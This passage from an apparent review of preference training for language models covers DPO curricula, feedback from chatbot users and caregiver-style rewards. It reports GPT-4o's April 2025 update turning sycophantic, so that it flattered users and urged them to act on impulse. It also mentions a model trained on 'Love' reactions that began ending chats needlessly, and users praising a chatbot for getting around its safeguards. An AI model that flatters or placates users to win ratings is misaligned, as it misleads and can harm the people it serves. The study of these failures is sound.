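Again, the experiment has no run that renews the reference model but fills the stages at random. Kumar and colleagues found that the full method scored 0.9 to 3.0 points lower than random-order DPO on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The method's benefits barely showed in accuracy on held-out preference pairs, which rose by only one to three points, so a developer who looked only at that figure might have concluded that order made no difference.

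Results from other kinds of training are mixed. On reasoning problems, *Ladders of Thought* (2026) found that easy-to-hard order beat random order and that hard-to-easy order did worst. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent advantage on deductive reasoning across several datasets and model families, with a fixed training budget. *RankPO* (2025) reported that a system for matching candidates to jobs improved steadily through a three-step curriculum but did better when all the data was pooled.

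Two studies of next-word training suggest why the results vary. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) retrained models on only the data that its curricula had used up to their best point, in shuffled order. This beat training on the full dataset in random order, so leaving out difficult text helped, but the curriculum order was better still. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), one order raised accuracy on a test of question grammar by about 9 points on average, while another lowered accuracy on a test of quantifiers by about 14, probably because it delayed the ordinary prose from which models learn them. Neither result shows a general benefit from starting with easy examples.

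### The dispute over hard pairs

If much of a curriculum's benefit comes from giving hard pairs less influence, a developer could drop them, as Gao, Li and colleagues recommend. They trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets, using all pairs in random order, all pairs from easy to hard, or only the easiest 50–60% in random order. Training on the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% on UltraFeedback. The easy pairs worked about equally well sorted or shuffled, so the benefit here came mostly from the selection.

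They argue that the hard pairs are beyond the model's capacity. Different models learned the pairs in a similar order, and the best share of the data to use rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. If the hard pairs were harmful only because their labels were wrong, it would be less clear why a larger model should benefit from more of them.

The researchers also tested the mislabelling explanation by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, which didn't help. This test rules out only the possibility that most of those labels were wrong, because if 30% were wrong, reversing them all would make 70% wrong. Reversing only the labels that a reward model contradicted raised one model's win rate slightly, from 12.5% to 13.1%. Training on the easiest half reached 28.9%, although the figure for ordinary DPO came from another team's model and the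 judge may have favoured the method's longer answers.

Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, which assumes access to a reward model that gives the true scores. Training on easier pairs consistently produced better reward models and policies, especially with small base models, and the advantage held when the estimated rewards were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% often worked as well as training on the full dataset. Curri-DPO's results are consistent with this, since training on the 1–4 pairs alone beat training on the 1–2 pairs alone on all four measures. The finding from active selection that DPO benefits from a strong contrast is also consistent with it.

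*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) recommends keeping the kind of pair that Gao, Li and colleagues discard. Training on the 10% of pairs with the smallest implied reward gaps beat training on the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, across four datasets and for both reward models and DPO. This measure is essentially the same as the one above, because a smaller implied gap always means a higher loss.

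Their explanation is that hard pairs provide a stronger training signal. The DPO gradient, like the reward model's, is weighted by $\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the implied reward gap, so a pair with no gap gets about ten times the weight of a pair with a gap of 3.

However, a strong signal may not be useful. If people prefer the first response with probability $p$ and the model predicts $q$, the average push on the gap over many labels is proportional to $p - q$. When people are evenly split and the model predicts 50%, each label pushes hard, but the pushes in opposite directions cancel out. The argument also concerns the gap under the model being trained, which is zero for every pair at the start, but Qi and colleagues typically measured the gap with a different model that had already been through preference training.

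That difference may explain part of the conflict. A pair that confuses a strong, finished model may be subtle, while one that confuses a half-trained copy of the policy may be too hard for it. The datasets and comparisons also differ, so this is a guess. A developer can find out which pairs work best in their own data by training separately on the easiest part, the hardest part and a random part, all of equal size and for the same number of steps.

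### Learning from hard pairs in another way

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found a use for the hard pairs without running DPO on them. In tests on three sets of 5,000 pairs, they saw DPO do worse as the score gap shrank, as the others had. They suspect the cause is a known problem called *likelihood displacement*. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of the two responses, so training can reduce it while making both less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. This happens more easily when the two texts are similar.

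Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs by score gap and changes the loss for the smallest gaps:

$$L = \begin{cases} \text{the ordinary DPO loss} & \text{if the score gap is at least } 0.5 \\ -\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log \pi(y_{w,t} \,|\, x, y_{w,<t}) & \text{if it is smaller} \end{cases}$$

In the second line, the model imitates the preferred response $y_w$, which has $T$ tokens, and ignores the rejected response. On UltraFeedback, this step used 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the total, and came after DPO on the rest.

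In their tests with ordinary DPO, sorting beat random order, and imitating the preferred responses in the hard pairs improved the results further. MixDPO outperformed DPO and several variants on three benchmarks judged by language models. Imitation is a fairly safe way to use a doubtful label. If two replies to the presenter are both good, imitating the wrong one does little harm, whereas DPO would make the better one less likely. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that the quality of the preferred responses matters most in DPO, which also suggests that a good response is worth keeping even when its comparison isn't worth using.

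It is less clear that the benefit depends on the pairs being hard. Training the model to imitate the preferred responses from an equal number of easy pairs would show whether it just needed more practice at writing good answers.

### Subtle distinctions and noisy labels

A small gap in scores can mean that two responses have a real difference that is easy to miss. Suppose two replies to the presenter are nearly identical, but one suggests a rehearsal tomorrow evening, after the talk. A model may score them almost equally, while nearly everyone who reads carefully will choose the reply without that mistake. A small gap can also mean that the responses are about equally good. If the model scores the preferred response well below the other, the label may be a mistake.

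A few more labels can separate these cases. Suppose five new annotators judge the pair independently. The table shows how often they would support the original label.

| Share of people who agree with the original label | 4 or 5 of 5 agree | 2 or 3 agree | 0 or 1 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (subtle distinction) | 92% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 50% (near tie or divided tastes) | 19% | 63% | 19% |
| 10% (mistaken label) | under 0.1% | 8% | 92% |

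Checking every hard pair this way would be expensive, but collecting five labels on each of 200 randomly chosen hard pairs takes only 1,000 judgements. If most of the pairs are subtle, the developer has reason to keep such pairs and train on them late, or to use a larger model. If labellers disagree on most of them, training on them with DPO will teach the model little, and it makes more sense to use imitation or remove the pairs. If many labels are wrong, the developer needs to correct the data before choosing an order.

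### Demonstrations before preferences

The order of whole stages matters too. Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, or *demonstrations*, before training it on preferences. Both kinds of data cost money, so Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied how to divide a fixed number of examples between them. They ran over 1,000 training runs on summarisation, helpfulness, following instructions and school mathematics, with budgets of up to 20,000 examples and models of under 10 billion parameters.

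With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger datasets, a higher share of preference pairs generally did better. On three of the tasks, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000, three-quarters of them demonstrations.

Spending nothing on demonstrations hurt results, though, particularly in mathematics. Spending under 10% of the budget on demonstrations before DPO improved results on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, by 15–20% compared with running DPO directly on the base model. The researchers call the difficulty of starting directly from the base model the *cold-start problem*. The base model often answered with a single word or phrase, even when told to work step by step. After DPO alone on 10,000 pairs, it showed some reasoning but still didn't follow the required format.

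The divergence penalty helps explain this. If the base model writes a worked solution in the right format once in a million attempts, making that format nearly certain takes a KL divergence of about 13.8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty subtracts 1.38 from the reward before the solutions become any more accurate. Training on demonstrations first changes the model from which divergence is measured, so later training isn't penalized for adopting the format. Consistent with this, Raghavendra and colleagues found that a smaller $\beta$ slightly improved DPO on the base model. For style, where the base model is already closer to the goal, demonstrations brought more gradual gains.

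The right division also depends on what each type of data costs. The main experiments treated a demonstration and a preference pair as equally expensive, but when the researchers generated the mathematics data with GPT-4o, a demonstration cost about twice as much (\$0.0023 against \$0.0011). The difference may be larger with human annotators, because writing a good answer usually takes longer than choosing one. A developer who starts from a model that already answers like an assistant has less need for this first stage, unless the new task calls for a kind of answer the model rarely gives.

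## Learning from people's ordinary use of a chatbot

Paid annotators judge answers to other people's questions, whereas chatbot users with their own questions know what they wanted, and many react when they don't get it. If the panicking presenter gets a poor reply, they may click thumbs-down, rephrase the question, complain, or copy the one helpful sentence and leave. A rating is *explicit feedback*, and the other reactions are *implicit feedback* because nobody asked for a judgement.

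### Turning behaviour into labels

Each reaction needs an interpretation before it can become a label, and most have more than one.

| What the user does | Usual label | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Good or bad response | They liked the tone, or disliked a justified refusal |
| Rephrases the question | Bad response | They changed their mind about what to ask |
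| Complains | Bad response, with a hint for rewriting it | They want something they hadn't mentioned |
| Corrects a mistake | Bad response, with material for a better one | The user is wrong |
| Edits a draft | The edited version is better than the original | They fixed only part of it |
| Copies the text | Good response | They want to check it elsewhere |
| Picks one of two answers | Preference pair | They clicked at random to carry on |

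Follow-up questions are particularly ambiguous. For example, the presenter might ask what to do if they forget their words. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) counts a request for missing information as negative feedback, while *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counts a relevant follow-up question as positive because it signals engagement.

Definitions also affect how common feedback appears to be. Peng and colleagues had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free chatbot service whose users agreed to share their logs. The model found negative feedback in 17% of the messages and positive feedback in 1%. Liu and colleagues read 109 conversations themselves, from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection from Chatbot Arena, and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages.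 When they gave the same task to GPT-4o-mini, it chose the right one of six categories only 49% of the time, so training labels produced this way can contain many errors.

### Who is missing from the ratings

tianpan.co's *Why Your Thumbs-Down Data Is Lying to You* (2026), a blog post for software developers, puts explicit ratings at 1–3% of interactions. The post gives no source for this figure. It also counts interactions, so it doesn't imply that only 1–3% of users ever rate anything.

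*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports a better-documented figure from a study of 372 Google developers using an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers rated 0.6% of about 36,000 turns, and 2% of conversations contained a rating. A language model detected praise or frustration in the developers' own messages in about 8% of turns, and nearly all of it was negative. The model's labels matched human labels in 75% of a sample.

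Low coverage would be a minor problem if the people who rate were typical. But people who are delighted or annoyed have more reason to click than people who got an adequate answer. Let $q$ be the share of users who are satisfied, and let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the chances that a satisfied and a dissatisfied user leave a rating. If everyone rates honestly, then

$$\frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{r_+}{r_-}$$

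*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a chatbot with 34% positive ratings and an estimated true satisfaction of 83%. By the formula, this gap would arise if dissatisfied users were about 9.5 times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating. The 83% comes from an earlier document on the same correction method, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't confirm that the method works.

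Their method groups conversations by topic, estimates satisfaction within each group, and weights each group by its share of all conversations. They tested it on simulated ratings, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth. The method reduced the error from 25–43 percentage points for the raw average to 4–13, but it needed prior information about how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to leave a rating. Without that information, the error was 22–33 points, because a given mix of ratings is compatible with almost any $q$ if the response rates are unknown.

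Morandi and Viswanathan say that an operator can get this information from the feedback channel itself. That seems optimistic, since a surplus of thumbs-down ratings could come from many unhappy users or from a few who click readily. Asking a small random sample of users whether they were satisfied would help distinguish these cases.

Selection in who chooses to rate responses can do less harm to training than to measuring satisfaction. If dissatisfied users are 9.5 times as likely as satisfied users to rate any given response, the log-odds of a thumbs-up fall by the same amount for every response, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when that ratio differs between kinds of answer. If flattery makes satisfied people more willing to click, flattering answers will look better than they are. Frequent raters also have more influence, and tianpan.co warns that they may be experienced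 users with unusually high standards.

### Do complaints help?

A complaint contains more information than a thumbs-down because users often explain what went wrong. Liu and colleagues tested whether a model can learn from these explanations. They collected questions whose original answers had drawn complaints, then used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of the original chatbots, to answer them again. They gave it only the question in one version, and added the old answer and the complaint in the other. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate 20,000 of the new answers.

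GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 longer and more complex requests from WildBench:

| Source of conversations and model | MT-Bench, question only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, question only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
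| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely.

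This is plausible because of how the training data pairs questions with answers. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan, the training example pairs the original request with the new vegan recipe and leaves out the complaint. The model then learns to give vegan recipes to people who didn't ask for them.

In the LMSYS data, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around the chatbot's safeguards, and users were congratulating it for complying. Training that simply encouraged praised answers and discouraged criticised ones had mixed results.

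In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that complaints are more useful than such results suggest, and that AI judges do not detect this. They first removed complaints that reflected personal wishes, like the one about vegan pasta. A language model classified only 48% of the complaints as relevant to everyone asking the same question. They then had two models revise 1,000 criticised answers, with and without the complaint. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision fixed the user's problem, and separately compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint.

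| Model revising the answer | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint | Judge preferred the complaint-based revision when only that one fixed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The judge could call a tie, so it didn't necessarily choose the unfixed answer in the other 66% of cases. The check for fixes is also unreliable on real conversations, where its agreement with human annotators was only 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, so the judge may have been right in some of these cases. And because the checking model saw the complaint, it may have favored revisions that responded to it, whether or not they were correct.

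The researchers therefore ran a cleaner test by inserting errors into good answers to 500 difficult questions. For example, they might delete the condition from a database command so that it erased every account instead of only the inactive ones. Kappa was 0.81 in this test. Feedback explaining the correction raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 86% to 96%. The judge preferred the revision made with feedback 55% of the time when only that revision had removed the error.

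Even very short feedback helped in a smaller run. Telling Gemini 3 Flash only that something was wrong raised its success rate to 90%, and naming the problem raised it to 93%. A thumbs-down may therefore help a model revise an answer even when the user doesn't explain it.

The judge failed more often on errors that models could not fix by themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose correctly 88% of the time on questions where it could remove the error unaided, but 72% of the time where it had needed feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that revisions made without feedback contained more stylistic changes, which the judge tended to favour.

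This is a serious problem for evaluations that rely on AI judges. User feedback is most valuable when it supplies information the model lacks, but a similar model is then least likely to detect the improvement. A developer could train on good feedback, see the judge's score fall, and discard the feedback. Showing the judge the user's complaint would help, but it would also make the judge more likely to reward answers for agreeing with the user. Running the code, checking the fact, or asking the user who complained is safer where possible.

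Judge error could explain part of the WildBench losses, but probably not all of them. Scores from the same judge model rose on MT-Bench. In a separate comparison on LMSYS, a reward model scored the complaint-based answer above the fresh one only 19% of the time when its input left out the complaint, but 48% of the time, close to even, when the complaint was included. Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied only the revision of single answers, so their results don't show that training on complaints would make a model better at new questions.

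### A reward model built from conversations

Peng and colleagues used the follow-up messages in WildChat to train a reward model, WildReward, without preference pairs. A language model sorted users' reactions into five levels of satisfaction, defaulting to neutral when there was no strong evidence. Dropping the neutral cases left 186,000 responses labeled from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction).

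The reward model learns to answer three yes-or-no questions about each response: is its label $y$ above 1, above 2, and above 3? The loss is the ordinary logistic loss summed over these questions, and the reward is

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If the three probabilities for a reply are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, its reward is 2.6. Training uses the order of the levels without assuming that they are equally far apart. The reward is the expected level of satisfaction, so unlike a Bradley–Terry score, it means the same thing across prompts.

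The 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0 on RewardBench, well below the 95.1 of the best earlier model in the comparison. But it scored 69.7 on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether superficial cues such as length distort a reward model's scores. None of the eight earlier models exceeded 62.8 on that part. The researchers suggest this is because real users complain about long answers that are wrong. Data from ten times as many users produced better reward models, even with the same number of labels.

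Using WildReward to choose response pairs for DPO, with new responses generated throughout training, raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6. Using an earlier reward model raised it to 60.4. The gains with WildReward included school mathematics (83.6 to 87.9), where the correctness of an answer doesn't depend on an AI judge's opinion of its style.

Even a few user complaints can distort a reward model. People often object when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues found 572 complaints about justified refusals, about 0.3% of the data, and corrected their labels. The correction raised the share of relevant tests in which the smaller version of WildReward preferred a proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. But on harmless requests, it lowered the share of tests in which the model preferred a helpful answer to a refusal from 97.0% to 72.0%.

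### Edits and side-by-side choices

A developer can use people's edits to a chatbot's drafts in the same two ways as paid annotators' edits, by training a model to imitate the edited text or to prefer it to the original. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) adds a third use, in which the amount of editing is a penalty that the model learns to reduce through reinforcement learning.

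Which method works best depends partly on how thoroughly people edit. If the presenter changes only the greeting of a drafted email and leaves the stiff closing, a model that imitates the result will learn the closing too. The edited email is still better than the draft, though, so the pair remains a correct comparison. The researchers prove an upper bound on each method's error, assuming that people's edits tend to move towards better responses in a particular, consistent way. The bound for imitation includes a term for partial edits that doesn't shrink with more data. The bound for DPO has no such term, but it requires the data to cover enough of the alternatives.

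They tested imitation and DPO with a language model playing the user. "Thorough" users applied all of their preferences in each edit, and "partial" users applied only some. The table shows how much thorough users then had to edit new drafts, as a fraction of the draft's length, so lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
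|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

In line with the theory, imitation did much worse on summaries when the edits were partial. Combining the losses worked very well on summaries but not on emails with partial edits. The last method tries each trained model on real requests and increasingly uses the one whose drafts need the least editing. It was not the best in any of the four cases, but it was always within about 0.08 of the best. Real users may behave differently from these simulated ones, since they also leave mistakes they haven't noticed or don't have time to fix.

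Chatbots sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better. This yields ordinary preference pairs from people who understand the question, but some of them will click without reading. A developer can't easily insert test questions or repeat a pair, because the users decide what to ask. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with models of different quality. If careful users prefer model A's answer with average probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ between 0 and 1 picks it with probability

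$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $\mu = 0.74$, a fully attentive user would pick A about 37 times in 50, and a user with attentiveness $\eta = 0.2$ would do so about 27 times. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, then uses each person's choices to estimate that person's attentiveness.

Cai and Li simulated 400 users who made 50 choices each, using a reward model in place of careful judgement. They removed the 20% of users who seemed least attentive and ran DPO on the remaining pairs. Across four settings, the trained model's win rate against the starting model was 1 to 6 percentage points higher than with all the pairs. When both answers came from the same model, $\mu$ was 0.5 and filtering had no effect, because attentive and careless users then pick each side equally often.

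Like test questions, this filter can screen out people with unusual tastes, such as someone who carefully and consistently chooses brisk replies over model A's warmer ones. The simulation couldn't reveal this problem because all its attentive users shared the same reward model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure involving user ratings is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, which reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

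The update combined several changes, including to memory and data freshness. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably contributed to the increase in sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

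A small change in weights can have this effect. For example, if flattery gains 1 point on the ratings signal and loses 0.5 on the main one, it lowers the total reward by 0.2 when the ratings have a weight of 0.3. When the weight is 0.6, flattery raises the total by 0.1, and training will encourage it.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mainly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Despite the testers' concerns, OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and it later called this the wrong decision.

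By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and hasn't published a comparison of the update with and without the ratings signal, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the problem. The case is clearer evidence about evaluation, because the trial measured whether users liked the model and its results wrongly supported releasing it.

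### Approval now and benefit later

A presenter might rate a chatbot's reply the evening before a talk. If the reply says they are already well prepared, it may earn a thumbs-up, even if a rehearsal would have helped more. The presenter is rating honestly but can't yet know how well the reply worked, so the rating measures how it felt.

There is some evidence of this gap in other chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with Claude that had a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations overall. Disempowerment here means undermining people's control over their own beliefs, values or actions. But the ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different response.

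*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users would leave a "Love" reaction, then trained chatbots with a moderate or a high weight on that prediction and randomly assigned real users to them. More weight led to more Love reactions and a bubblier tone. The model with the high weight also started ending conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because friendly goodbyes attract Love reactions.

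This result supports limiting the weight given to user ratings and checking the model for new habits as that weight increases. It doesn't identify a safe weight, because the number of reactions kept rising even as the model's behaviour got worse.

OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before release, to let some users try new models early, and to block a release over behaviour problems even when the trial results look good. The April case gives some support to the last promise, because the testers noticed something that did not show up in the trial results. But they did not identify the problem, and a rule that lets vague doubts block a release would also stop some good models.

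OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This addresses the cause more directly, but the statement gave no results, and long-term satisfaction is hard to measure. It is easy to record whether people come back, but Nam and colleagues found that developers who expressed more positive feelings were only slightly more likely to return in the following weeks (a correlation of 0.15). People may also return because they have come to depend on a chatbot, so a higher return rate wouldn't prove that it had helped them.

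A developer could instead ask a random sample of users, a few days later, how the advice worked out. This would take more work than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and some people wouldn't answer. But the presenter would have given the talk by then and could say whether the advice had helped.

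## Reproducing the social feedback children receive

Children learn to talk from far less language than large language models do. By a common estimate, a child hears at most about 100 million words by age 12, while the models are trained on trillions. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 100 million to 1 billion words by age 13, and puts a modern model's training text at about 10 trillion. Even on the higher estimate for children, the model is trained on 10,000 times as many words.

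Many differences could contribute to this gap. For example, children can see and touch the things people talk about, and brains differ from artificial networks. One hypothesis is that interaction explains part of the gap. A language model first learns from text that people wrote, whereas a child says things and people react, much as chatbot users do. If such reactions help children learn grammar, similar ones might help a model learn from less text.

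### The dispute over correction

Researchers have argued for decades about whether children get usable correction. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* gives the textbook example of why this matters. A child who hears "The boy will win" and "Will the boy win?" could infer that a question moves the auxiliary verb to the front. That rule could turn "The boy who can swim will win" into the incorrect "Can the boy who swim will win?" The child may never have heard that sentence, but this is weak evidence that it is wrong, because the child hasn't heard countless correct sentences either. Some linguists conclude that the language children hear can't teach them such facts, so they must be born with some knowledge of grammar.

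Regular correction would weaken this argument by ruling out wrong guesses. But in 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon found that caregivers rarely correct grammar explicitly, and later researchers looked for subtler cues. In *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback*, Fourtassi (2026) gives the example of a child who says "Need some milk". The caregiver answers "Hm?", and the child tries again with "I need some milk".

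Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, compare several kinds of reply that might contain such a cue:

| Caregiver's reply | Example | What the child might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | "Okay", "yeah" | They understood me |
| Clarification request | "Huh?", "What?" | Something was wrong with what I said |
| Reuse of the child's sentence structure | "Mommy eats too", after "I eat" | People do build sentences this way |
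| Staying on topic | A reply about the same thing | They understood what I meant |
| Warmth | "That's amazing!" | That was a good thing to say |

Good evidence suggests that some of these replies vary with grammar. *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors*, a large study of transcripts, found that caregivers were more likely to acknowledge grammatical utterances and to ask for clarification after ungrammatical ones. Children's next attempts after such requests tended to be more grammatical. According to *Child-Robot Interactions for Second Language Tutoring to Preschool Children*, adults usually give negative feedback by repeating what the child said in the correct form, such as answering "he runned" with "he ran".

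However, each reply is weak evidence. Suppose that 30% of a child's utterances are ungrammatical, and that a caregiver asks for clarification after 10% of the ungrammatical utterances and 5% of the grammatical ones. After a request, the chance that the utterance was ungrammatical rises from 30% to only 46%. The child would have to use one way of speaking nearly 300 times to tell whether it attracts requests 10% or 5% of the time, with a 5% risk of error in either direction.

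A toddler might easily leave out "I" 300 times, but few children would say anything like "Can the boy who swim will win?" that often. This kind of feedback therefore more plausibly helps children learn common structures than the rare ones cited in the argument for inborn grammar. The child also faces a credit assignment problem, because "Hm?" could be a response to the grammar, a mumbled word or a noisy kitchen.

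### A separate reward for each kind of reply

A direct test would withhold one kind of reply from some children for years, which would be unethical. Liu and colleagues used small language models instead. They worked with CHILDES, a large collection of transcribed conversations between children and caregivers, and followed three steps:

1. Train a small model in the style of GPT-2, with two layers, to predict the next word in 0.1, 1 or 10 million words of caregivers' speech. Leave out what the children said.
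2. Score every caregiver's reply for one kind of feedback, such as warmth. Train a reward model to predict that score from the child's utterance alone.
3. Train the language model against the reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

As in ordinary RLHF, the reward model stands in for people, so no caregiver ever answers the language model.

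The scores came from automatic tools. For structure reuse, the researchers listed the pairs of neighbouring word classes in each utterance, such as a pronoun followed by a verb. If $C$ is the set of pairs in the child's utterance and $A$ the set in the adult's reply, the score is

$$\frac{|C \cap A|}{\max(|C|, |A|)}$$

If a child says "I want milk" and the caregiver answers "You want milk?", both utterances consist of the same part-of-speech pairs, pronoun–verb and verb–noun, so the score is 1. The researchers measured how well the reply stayed on topic by comparing the embeddings of the two utterances. They used other programs to identify clarification requests and acknowledgements, and to estimate how supportive, approving and warm each reply was.

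The main test was how often the trained models' own sentences were grammatical. A classifier made for conversations with children judged up to 10,000 utterances from each run. The table shows the estimated change in the probability that an utterance is grammatical, compared with models that had only learned from caregivers' speech:

| Reply that the reward model predicts | 1 million words | 10 million words |
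|---|---|---|
| Structure reuse | +0.077 | +0.060 |
| Clarification request (penalised) | +0.050 | +0.031 |
| Acknowledgement | +0.017 | +0.017 |
| Warmth | −0.038 | −0.031 |
| Staying on topic | −0.092 | −0.061 |

Only the changes for acknowledgement could easily be due to chance. That result may be weak because caregivers say "yes" or "okay" to almost anything. *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions* counted words such as "yes" and "right" in CHILDES and found them about 20 times as common as "no", "wrong" and "incorrect".

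The figures account for utterance length and made-up words, both of which can affect the classifier. The researchers also trained nine models with different random seeds for each combination of reward and amount of text. A second measure of grammaticality showed broadly the same pattern. With only 0.1 million words of initial training, the models produced so many made-up words that the results were too noisy to interpret.

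### Why some rewards made grammar worse

Liu and colleagues expected caregivers to stay on topic when they understood the child, which should favour well-formed sentences. But caregivers also stay on topic when they repair an error. If a child says "Want milk" and the caregiver answers "You want milk?", the meaning barely changes, so the reply gets a high topic score. A reward model trained on these scores may therefore learn to favour the errors that caregivers repair.

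The same reply gets only 0.5 for structure reuse, because the child's utterance has one word-class pair and the caregiver's has two. Adding the missing word lowers the score, so this measure penalises the child's omission, while the topic measure does not. This difference fits the results well, but the researchers offer repair only as a possible explanation. They could test it by removing replies that repair errors and retraining the topic reward model.

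The reward for warmth led to longer utterances, which leave more room for mistakes, but length can't fully explain the lower grammaticality because the estimates already allow for it. Caregivers may respond warmly to what a child means or does, whether or not the sentence is grammatical. Liu and colleagues note that earlier research on parenting found no specific link between affectionate behaviour and language development.

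Both rewards changed the models in other ways that could help a learner. Longer utterances might give a child more practice with sounds. The topic reward increased the share of content words, such as nouns and verbs, and produced a more varied vocabulary than the other kinds of feedback did. Studies of children have also linked on-topic replies to vocabulary growth.

Structure reuse helps because adults mostly speak grammatically, so they are more likely to reuse a child's structure when it was correct, even if they don't intend to teach. In earlier research on real families, children whose caregivers reused more of their structures later did better on a measure of grammar.

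Still, the measure is crude. The paper's own example, "Mommy eats too" in reply to "I eat", would score 0, because "Mommy" is a noun and "I" is a pronoun. The model trained on this reward also seems to repeat one sentence pattern, as in "he is a turtle" and "i am a monkey". A model can make fewer mistakes by keeping to a few safe sentences. Liu and colleagues say some narrowing is expected, because learning from negative feedback means dropping ungrammatical options.

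The results may also have been affected by a rule that gave a reward of −1 to any utterance shorter than three words or still unfinished after 20. The comparison models had no reinforcement learning, so they never trained under this rule. The rule can't explain the whole pattern, since the models rewarded for warmth and topic also trained under it and got worse. A run with the same rule and a constant reward for all other utterances would show how much the rule contributed.

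### Better sentences without better test scores

None of the caregiver rewards reliably improved results on *minimal pairs*, pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. In Fourtassi's example, "The dogs in the park are jumping" must get a higher probability than "The dog in the park are jumping". Liu and colleagues used two collections of these pairs, BLiMP and Zorro. Zorro has a vocabulary suited to CHILDES.

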